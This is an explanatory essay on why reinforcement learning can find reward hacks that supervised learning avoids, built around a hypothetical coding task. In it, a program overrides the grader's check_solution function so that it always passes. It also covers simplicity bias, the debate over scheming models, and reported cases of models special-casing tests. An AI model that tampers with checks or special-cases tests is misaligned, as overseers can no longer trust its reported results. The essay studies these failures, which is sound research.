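# Exploration in reinforcement learning as a route to low-prior loophole solutions

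## Learning from fixed examples and learning from one's own attempts

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having a person write it out. The program is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, people assemble a fixed set of inputs and correct outputs, and training adjusts the network to reproduce those outputs. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are usually trained in both ways.

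Scoring rules have gaps that training can exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects examples, including a boat-racing game in which the boat spun in circles picking up bonus items and ignored the race track. Many results on supervised learning suggest that neural networks learn simple functions when several would fit the data, and some writers infer that training is unlikely to produce convoluted exploits of its objective. Whether this inference holds for reinforcement learning depends on how the two procedures work, and a single programming task can illustrate both.

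### A thousand correct solutions

Suppose a company wants a language model that solves programming exercises, each a short description such as "return the median of a list of numbers". For the first version of the training, the company collects 1,000 exercises, and its engineers write and check a correct program for each.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every point it gives each possible next token a probability. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, describes learning from examples as raising the probability of the token that the expert wrote next in each example. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is the sum, over all 1,000 exercises, of −log π(solution | exercise), where π(solution | exercise) is the probability that the model gives to the whole stored program.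 The loss would reach zero if the model gave every stored solution a probability of 1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes which direction of change in each parameter reduces the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly that way. The 1,000 stored solutions stay the same throughout training.

Many different functions can achieve the same low loss on the 1,000 examples. One network might learn a general method for finding medians, while another might reproduce the stored median program word for word and write nonsense when an exercise requires the second-largest number. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one of these functions rather than another. A bias toward functions with short descriptions or little variation is called a simplicity bias.

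### Programs graded by their tests

In the second version, the company keeps the exercises but not the solutions. Its engineers write tests for each exercise. They also write a grader that loads the model's program, calls a function named check_solution, and records a reward of 1 if that function reports no failures and 0 if it reports any.

In this set-up the model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model this way by treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The probability of a complete answer is then the product of its token probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy and then scored. Training runs in a loop. The policy writes several programs for an exercise, and the grader scores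 them. The update then raises the probability of the programs that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly, and the updated policy writes the next batch. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average score over exercises and over the policy's own rollouts.

However, the grader contains a mistake. It loads the model's program into the same session as its own check_solution function, so a program that defines a function with that name replaces the original. If the replacement always reports success, the program receives a reward of 1 even if it doesn't compute medians correctly.

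None of the 1,000 stored solutions tampers with the tests, and none will unless someone adds one that does. The supervised loss therefore has no term that falls when the model becomes more likely to tamper. If anything, training on those exercises makes tampering less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so raising the probability of the stored solution takes probability from the alternatives, including the exploit. In the second version, sampling from the policy may produce the exploit by accident, without anyone having to write it. The tampering program then enters the training data with the highest score available. The update makes it more likely, so the policy that generates the next batch writes it slightly more often.

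OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, warns programmers about this dependence. An ordinary loss is computed on data that do not depend on the parameters, whereas here the data must come from the most recent policy. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* draws the same contrast between a closed, stationary data set and an open one that shifts over time. The tutorial also warns that the quantity labeled "loss" in the code does not measure performance in reinforcement learning, and that it can fall on one batch while the policy gets worse. It recommends watching the average reward instead. But in the coding task the average reward comes from the faulty grader, so it would climb as the exploit spread. Verma reports a milder case from a real training run, in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell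 from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The two versions differ in where the programs come from and in how the update weights them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes many training methods with one formula, which takes each answer, finds the parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by a weight, and averages the results. Supervised learning takes its answers from a fixed set and gives each a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning takes them from the current policy and derives the weight from the reward.

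*DeepSeekMath* also compared two methods that differ only in the source of the answers. Both train on a model's correct answers without penalising wrong ones, but the first samples from the initial model, while the second keeps sampling from the model as it changes. They performed about equally early on, and the second did clearly better later, once the model had diverged from its initial version. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment on shortening models' reasoning. Continual resampling shortened the reasoning quickly and preserved accuracy, while training on fixed data sets shortened it only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. Neither comparison involved a loophole, but they show that the source of the data can change what a model learns even when the training objective stays the same.

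A fixed data set can still contain exploits. If the company had gathered its 1,000 solutions by letting a model write programs and keeping whatever the faulty grader passed, the exploit could have been among them, and ordinary supervised learning would have copied it. The first version avoids this because engineers wrote and checked the programs.

### Loopholes and reward hacks

The mistake in the grader is a loophole, a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. A program that replaces the test function instead of solving the exercise is a reward hack, a behaviour that earns reward through a loophole without doing the intended task.

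Skalse and colleagues give the underlying idea a formal shape. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which training actually uses. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A policy that honestly solves 60% of the exercises earns 0.6 on both. One that always replaces the test function and solves nothing earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the company's grader is hackable.

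Omitting part of what one wants does not always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms. This changes when policies may act at random, as language models do when they sample. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any imperfect grader is therefore hackable by this standard.

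The paper concedes that this standard is strict. Hackability requires only that a worse policy with a higher score exists, even if training never finds it. The paper suggests that future work measure hackability in proportion to how likely optimisation is to encounter the relevant policies. For the coding task, this measure would depend on how likely the model is to write a program that replaces check_solution, a likelihood that is not part of the definition.

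*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a program as a hack if it scores at or above one threshold on the tests used in training and at or below another on a separate, trusted set. A program that replaces the test function but also solves the exercise would not count. A hack does not have to involve tampering. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists tasks with few possible answers as another source of loopholes, because random guessing on a true-or-false question earns the reward half the time without any reasoning.

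### How GRPO scores a rollout

In the coding task, a reward of 1 is more informative on an exercise that the policy nearly always fails than on one that it always solves. Reinforcement learning methods therefore often base the update on the advantage, which is a rollout's score minus the average score it is compared with. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the change.

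An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of a group of answers sampled from the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage is measured only against the others in its group.

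Suppose the policy writes 16 programs for the median exercise. Three solve it, one replaces the test function, and twelve fail. The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four passing programs each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the twelve failures each get about −0.6. The hack gets the same advantage as the three correct solutions because GRPO computes advantages only from the rewards. If all 16 programs had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the policy would have learned nothing from the exercise.

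Clipping and a KL penalty both limit the update. Clipping caps how much a single batch can shift the probability of an answer. The KL penalty discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model, the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins. Making a behaviour common therefore incurs a larger penalty if the starting model rarely produced it. Researchers choose the strength of the penalty by setting its coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the same company, set it at 0.001 when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also replaced the reference model, against which the penalty compares the policy, with the latest policy every 400 steps.

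That run lasted 10,400 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model itself wrote all of the roughly 5.3 million answers. The system generated them in blocks of 8,192 and spread each block over 16 updates, so some answers came from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being updated.

### Where the starting model comes from

Reinforcement learning rarely starts with an untrained network. As Verma points out, if every attempt fails, the update has nothing to reinforce, so developers first train the model by imitation until some of its attempts succeed. This begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Its developers pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens, continued with about 100 billion tokens weighted towards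 science and reasoning, and extended the length of text it can handle. They then fine-tuned it on example answers, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training that ends with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO and rewards that a program can check.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a partial exception. Its developers went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning because they hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit the model's exploration. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers graded code by running it against test cases, and they avoided neural networks as graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such graders. Verma agrees that a program is harder to fool than a learned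 judge, but adds that it can still check the wrong thing, which a policy will then optimise.

Both kinds of learning therefore affect whether the model learns the exploit in the coding task. Training on fixed text, including any simplicity bias it brings, sets the probability that the starting model will replace check_solution in its first batch of programs. After that, the policy's own attempts supply the data, and the grader's scores determine which attempts training strengthens. The evidence for simplicity bias is mostly about which function a network learns from fixed data. Can we also use it to predict what a policy will find when the data depend on its own search?

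## Simplicity bias in supervised learning and the argument that it protects against loopholes

The basic evidence for simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. Researchers give a network random weights (the parameters that scale the signals between its units), record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. Simple functions turn up far more often than complicated ones. Other experiments check whether training preserves this imbalance.

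### Which functions random weights produce

Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, can be counted because there are finitely many for any given number of inputs. Three inputs have eight possible combinations of values, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, which gives 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

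Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units each, and checked that it could express almost all of the possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). On that curve, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. If every function were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

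The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured how well the string compresses, using a standard measure called Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function that always answers 0 compresses to almost nothing, while a random list of answers hardly compresses at all. The results fit an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

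P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on P(f) by the same factor. A complicated function therefore can't be common, though a simple one can still be rare. The same researchers found a similar relationship in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

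Researchers call P(f) the prior over functions because it describes the network before training on any data. Many discussions of loopholes use "prior" more broadly.

### From random weights to trained networks

Suppose someone kept drawing random weights and threw away every network that made a mistake on a data set S. Bayes' rule gives the share of the surviving networks that compute f:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise

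P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data. The data rule out the other functions, and those that remain keep the same relative probabilities they had under the prior.

In a simple example, three switches, a, b and c, control a lamp. The true rule is that the lamp is on exactly when a is on. The data include six of the eight possible settings, leaving out the one with only b and c on and the one with only a and b on. The lamp could be off (0) or on (1) in each missing setting, so four functions fit the data. The priors below are invented for illustration.

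| Rule for the lamp | Prior P(f) | Share after the data, P(f given S) |
|---|---|---|
| On if a is on | 2.0% | 80% |
| On if a is on, or if b and c are both on | 0.2% | 8% |
| On if a is on, unless b is on and c is off | 0.2% | 8% |
| Copies c if b is on, and copies a otherwise | 0.1% | 4% |

All four rules have a perfect record on the six examples. The first wins because random weights produce it more often.

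In practice, people usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, rather than by drawing random weights and discarding failures. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD produces each function about as often as random drawing does. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopped each copy once it classified every training example correctly, and recorded how it labelled a set of test examples. The frequency of each labelling closely matched an estimate of P(f | S) for several kinds of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Among functions that fit the training data, P(f | S) varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD landed on the same tiny group of high-probability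 functions. The batch size and the choice of optimiser made smaller differences. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the network's architecture, and only secondarily from SGD.

In these early experiments, the researchers could not vary the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit. On simple targets, the weakly biased networks made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs than the strongly biased ones. A learner that picked uniformly among the fitting functions did no better than chance. On very complex targets,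 all of them did badly. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, reports that one type of quantum neural network could express all 256 functions of three inputs but was not biased towards any of them, and it generalised worse than ordinary networks.

Even the weakly biased networks of 2023 gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This was not enough to offset the number of functions, which grows exponentially with complexity. In the strongly biased networks the two effects roughly cancelled, and random draws spread almost evenly across the levels of complexity. Complicated functions can therefore dominate as a group even when P(f) is tiny for each one. This matters for loopholes because there may be many exploits, and a designer usually wants to know whether training will find any of them.

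### Addition problems and poisoned networks

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) brought evidence of this kind into a debate about scheming, an AI risk in which a model feigns agreement with its designers during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) had discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. The argument is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and still score well in training, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

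Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than generalise to them. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

They illustrate this with an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), in which a small network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set of 992 problems leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that fit perfectly, a number with more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that would solve even half of the unseen problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the trained networks generalised to unseen problems, so SGD doesn't pick uniformly from the functions that fit.

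The addition experiment also shows that performance depends on the amount of training data. Caballero and colleagues varied the training set from 144 to 1,008 problems and found a sharp change at around 415, beyond which additional examples improved performance much faster. The architecture and any bias it carried were the same above and below that point. A preference for simple functions helped the network find addition only when there were enough examples to rule out the alternatives.

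Perhaps these networks generalise because they cannot represent the bad functions in the first place. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed otherwise by building bad networks deliberately. They added a second term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate "poison" set drawn from the same source as the training data:

loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set

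In both terms, p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and β sets the weight of the poison. A large enough network can drive both terms close to zero, which makes it right on the training set and wrong elsewhere. When the task was to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy. The poisoned networks classified the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing scores 50%. Huang and colleagues found such networks close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, the ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test and the poisoned one 28.2%, although both were perfect on the training set.

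They give a geometric explanation for why ordinary training misses these nearby failures. The weights of a good network can change much more than those of a poisoned network before the training loss rises, so good networks lie in wider regions of low loss. In high dimensions, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. A region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, where N is the number of weights.

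Later work partly supports this picture. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) used a better method to measure the regions around a network of 3.4 million parameters. As expected, the poisoned version ended training in a smaller region, but its region had been the larger one until about step 30,000. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the idea that volume explains generalisation, but they think the strongest version of that idea, that training is exactly Bayesian sampling, is probably false for real networks.

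How well SGD's solution generalises also depends on the starting weights. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting weights from which ordinary SGD, with no poison term, reaches a solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. Constructing these weights required only the unlabelled training inputs. Most measurements of simplicity bias use random starting weights, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from pretrained weights.

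### The protective argument and its premises

The case that simplicity bias protects against loopholes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training favours simple functions over complicated ones that do equally well on the objective.
2. Exploits of the objective are complicated or peculiar.
3. Training will therefore tend to avoid exploits.

Belrose and Pope make a similar argument about scheming. They write that networks favour functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed.

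They do expect some exploits. In one of their examples, a hospital system has a language model propose N plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. As N grows, they expect the system to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They don't expect it to choose a plan to hack the server and change the classifier's scores. On this view, strong selection still finds crude loopholes, so an argument that elaborate plots are unlikely may give little reassurance about ordinary reward hacking.

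### Does training favour simple functions?

The measurements above support the first premise for the networks and tasks the researchers studied, but how far the premise extends beyond them is less certain. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the bias to one design choice, the activation function, which is the rule each unit applies to its combined input before passing the result on. The most common activation function, ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

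Teney and colleagues used an outer training loop to design activation functions for particular data sets, choosing those that helped freshly initialised networks do well on held-out examples. For image classification, the best functions were nearly identical to commonly used ones, which suggests that the standard bias suits this task. On 16 tabular data sets, however, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, the new functions closed the performance gap between ordinary networks and decision trees. A single activation function designed for 22 arithmetic-like tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The networks that improved had generally learned more complicated functions than their ReLU counterparts.

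So the strength of the bias depends on the architecture, and a strong bias isn't always desirable. Teney and colleagues used small, plain networks, and they note that other studies have found simplicity bias in language models too. Their results narrow the first premise to a claim about particular architectures. They also point out that simplicity is only one aspect of inductive bias, since networks with equally complex functions differed in accuracy on one data set.

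### Are exploits complicated?

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope in a comment on their essay, and the reply applies to loopholes as much as to scheming. Carlsmith accepts that SGD does not usually overfit, but argues that this is reassuring about schemers only if one can name a property X and show that training favors models with X and that schemers lack it. Behaving similarly on training and test data doesn't qualify, because a schemer could pursue the same aim on both. Simplicity might not qualify either, because a schemer could have almost any goal, including a very simple one.

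In Carlsmith's analogy, Bob lives in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Based on those numbers alone, we would guess that Bob went to the cinema, but Bob went golfing. We learn something about Bob's taste in leisure from this, but hardly anything about which restaurant Bob chose. Likewise, knowing that training avoids overfitting doesn't necessarily let us infer whether it avoids some other kind of bad model.

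In the coding task, a policy that always replaces check_solution earns full reward on the training exercises and on any new exercises scored by the same grader, so by the grader's standard it generalises perfectly. The poisoned networks, however, failed on new data scored by the same standard as their training data. Evidence that training avoids such networks is therefore no reason to think it would avoid this exploit.

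The second premise, that the exploit is complicated, is true of only some exploits. An honest policy has to write a different program for each of the 1,000 exercises, whereas the hack can be the same few lines every time. That makes the hack a constant function from exercises to programs, like the Boolean function that always outputs 0, so it is simpler than solving the exercises by any measure based on compression. A more selective exploit, which solves easy exercises honestly and tampers only with hard ones, would be more complicated.

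The answer also depends on what "simple" means. In his report, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program needed to rewrite the model's algorithm from the number of parameters the model uses to carry it out, two measures that people often conflate. He also warns against "trivial simplicity", or calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. If simple just means probable, the first premise is true by definition, and the second becomes the claim that exploits are improbable, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Belrose and Pope make much the same point against arguments that schemers are simple.

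Even when one option is simpler, the difference may be too small to matter. Carlsmith argues that the relevant quantity is the extra complexity of using a concept the model has already learned. By a rough calculation in the report, a model that stores 2^50 concepts needs no more than about 50 bits on average to single out one of them as a goal. That is 50 parameters at one bit each, in a model that might have a trillion. Carlsmith acknowledges that the estimate is speculative, but the reasoning also applies to the coding task. A pretrained model has probably seen many programs that redefine a function, so it would need to learn little that is new to use the exploit.

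Supervised learning has also produced simple solutions that defeat the designers' purpose. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, and the networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly. A network could therefore improve its predictions by recognising the hospital, without detecting signs of disease in the lungs. A model trained on images from two hospital systems did well on new images from the same two but clearly worse on images from a third.

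Teney and colleagues produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs of objects, and in training either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits, which are easier to classify. When the researchers made the digits uninformative, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. New activation functions could make the networks rely more on the photographs, but with enough further training the networks still came to rely mainly on the digits.

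In cases like these, simplicity bias makes the problem worse. The shortcut fits the training data about as well as the intended solution and is simpler, so the bias favours it. If a loophole is a simple way to satisfy the objective, the first premise is a reason to expect the exploit.

### What the argument assumes about the data

Even if we set these objections aside and consider only exploits that really are complicated, the conclusion requires a further assumption. Simplicity bias is a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data equally well, and in every experiment above the researchers fixed the data before training began.

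Changing the data can reverse the ranking even when the prior, which is how often random weights produce each rule, stays the same. Suppose the lamp's data set gains a seventh example, in which b and c are on, a is off, and the lamp is lit. The simplest rule, which had 80% of the probability, no longer fits, so its probability drops to zero. The rule "on if a is on, or if b and c are both on" rises from 8% to 67%, and the rule that copies c or a rises from 4% to 33%.

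Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, observed something similar in real networks. They trained some networks on 600 handwritten digits and others on the full set of 60,000. The networks trained on the full set also fit the 600 digits and were far more accurate on new ones. But measured by loss on the 600, they occupied a much smaller region of weight space than the networks trained on those digits alone, and training on the 600 never produced them. Both regions shrank as data was added, but the region around the less accurate networks shrank faster, so the region around the more accurate ones became relatively large. Here the additional data led training to better solutions, but the same mechanism would lead it to worse ones if the additional data supported them.

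In the coding task, replacing check_solution may be the simplest policy available, but the 1,000 checked solutions contradict it, so its simplicity doesn't matter. Those solutions no longer rule it out in reinforcement learning, where the data are the policy's own graded programs. Belrose and Pope describe reinforcement learning as a generalised form of imitation, but this doesn't settle which behaviour will be available to imitate.

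The argument that simplicity bias protects against loopholes therefore needs a third premise, that the training data contain no exploits. In reinforcement learning, this depends on how often the policy produces an exploit during attempts at the task. That frequency differs from P(f), the probability that random weights compute a given function, and an exploit can be rare by one measure and common by the other.

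## What it means for a loophole to have a low prior

Saying that a loophole has a low prior may mean that few settings of a network's weights would produce the exploit, that the exploit takes a long description, that the starting model rarely writes it, or that the designers never thought of it. An exploit can be improbable in one of these senses but not in the others.

### Four kinds of improbability

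P(f) from the previous section, the share of weight settings that produce the function f, is also called the function's volume. Large networks have too many weights to find a particular function by drawing them at random. Scherlis and Belrose therefore start from a trained network and measure how far they can move its weights in random directions before its outputs change noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region where the outputs stay nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random weights would land in that region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Every useful language model is extremely improbable by this measure, whether or not it exploits anything. A small volume is therefore evidence against an exploit only if honest policies that score equally well have larger volumes.

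Description length has a standard definition, called Kolmogorov complexity:

K_U(f) = the length of the shortest program that makes machine U produce f

The machine U amounts to a choice of programming language. No procedure can calculate K exactly, so researchers usually approximate it with compression.

The bound on P(f) allows even simple functions to have small volumes. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, examined four sources of patterns, including folded RNA molecules and random polynomial curves. All four produced many patterns that were simple but rare. They then used complexity alone to guess which of two patterns was more probable. They were right 78–82% of the time when they drew the pairs in proportion to probability, and 63–80% when they drew them evenly from the list of patterns.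 Random guessing would score 50%. They suggest that one reason is that a limited system may have no short way to produce a pattern that a general-purpose computer could produce easily. A neural network is also a limited system, so an exploit that takes one line of code could still occupy little weight space.

The base rate is the share of the starting model's rollouts that show the behaviour. If π₀ is the starting model, x an exercise and y a program, then

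base rate = the average over exercises x of Σ π₀(y | x)

where the sum runs over every program y that shows the behaviour. An exploit that the model can write in thousands of ways may be fairly common even if each version is rare.

The obvious way to measure a base rate is to sample n programs and count. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that this fails when the rate is far below 1/n, because the count is almost always zero whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. If 10,000 attempts produce no exploits, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 by breaking a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones and multiplying their probabilities. For example, nine stages, each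 with a probability of one in ten, would give one in a billion.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried another method on a model it was fine-tuning on examples of exploits. The researchers supplied the opening words of reasoning that led towards an exploit, counted how often the model went on to write one, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to choose those opening words itself. At the first checkpoint, they estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, 100,000 times higher. An estimate like this can miss the model's most likely route to an exploit, so a very low figure is not good evidence that the exploit is rare.

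A base rate also depends on the prompt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of tasks, stricter wording in the prompt cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, even though the available exploits were just as short under either prompt.

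Whether the designers foresaw an exploit is a fact about them, not the model. Researchers could measure this foresight by asking the designers before training to list the exploits they expect, then comparing the list with what training produces. Limited foresight also makes base rates harder to measure, since researchers can only count exploits they know how to recognise. EleutherAI warns that researchers may precisely estimate the probability of one class of hacks and still overlook a more probable class.

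### Short or long, common or rare

People most easily confuse description length with base rate. The table gives an exploit of the coding task for each combination of the two. Length here means how much code the model has to write for one exercise.

| | Common in the starting model | Rare in the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Copying the visible example answers | Replacing the test function with one that always passes |
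| **Long description** | Hard-coding many expected outputs | A chain of several dependent steps |

Suppose an exercise includes the example that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. A one-line program that returns 2 for every list passes that example. The answer is in the prompt, so this exploit is probably common, especially on exercises that the model can't solve.

Replacing check_solution takes a few lines as well, but ordinary programs seldom redefine the function that grades them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built a small version of this situation in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model receives a puzzle, which is to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a file that checks its answer. It can solve the puzzle or edit the file so that the check always returns True. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 example answers, 1.2% of which were hacks. Even after this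 training, the models almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began.

A program that lists fifty inputs with their expected outputs is much longer, but it consists of if-statements and stored values, which are common in ordinary code. Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence that models readily write this kind of exploit. They took real software repair tasks and changed one expected value in the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks, and OpenAI's models usually cheated by special-casing, which means recognising the test and returning the value it checks for. These were finished models, though, and the starting models may have done this less often. A single altered test also needs only one special case, so the results are only indirect evidence that models would write fifty.

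One of the 26 types of exploit in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* requires two dependent steps. The grader computes the expected output from the same inputs that it passes to the program, so the program can overwrite those inputs with a case whose answer it knows and then return that answer. Doing only one of these earns nothing. Another exploit requires only a particular string in a comment. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, four types of exploit were absent from direct samples at the first three checkpoints. These were generally the more complicated ones, though there were exceptions. Long exploits may therefore tend to be rarer, but the always-passing test shows that a short one can be rare too.

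### The boat that circled

The best-known surprising loophole is the one found by the racing boat agent mentioned earlier, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, a player is supposed to finish a boat race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

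The exploit was probably unlikely only in the sense that the designers did not foresee it. It has a short description, "keep circling in the lagoon." A boat that steers at random will sometimes hit a target, and each hit earns points, so training can reward the first accidental hits and refine the timing later. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that is hard to reach by chance. The targets made reward easy to find but also let the boat earn more by circling than by finishing. In the coding task, by contrast, a partly completed exploit earns no reward.

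### Which argument needs which kind

The argument that simplicity bias protects against loopholes works only if exploits have a smaller volume or a longer description than honest policies that score equally well. A low base rate doesn't support the argument, because a preference for simple functions would favour a simple exploit even if the starting model rarely wrote it.

A different argument for optimism is that training will never sample an exploit with a low base rate, and so can never reward it. Whether this is true depends on how the base rate compares with the number of rollouts. The same is true of the opposing view that reinforcement learning will find the loophole. For that to happen, the exploit must turn up at least occasionally and earn more than the alternatives, but it need not be simple.

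Collections of surprising hacks like the boat show that designers fail to anticipate what their rewards encourage. They are weak evidence against the protective argument, because an exploit can surprise its designers and still be simple and easy to find. For the same reason, a designer who can't think of an exploit has learned little about whether training will find one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses the word "prior" in two of these senses. Its evidence about overfitting concerns which functions training selects from fixed data. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reward is the evidence and the penalty keeps the model close to its prior. That prior is the starting model, so an exploit's prior probability is its base rate under that model. Experiments with random weights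 bear on this base rate only indirectly, through whatever influence simplicity bias had on pretraining.

The protective argument fails most clearly for an exploit that is simple but rare. Simplicity bias favours such an exploit, and the only obstacle is that the policy has to write it once before training can reward it.

### One exploit for a thousand exercises

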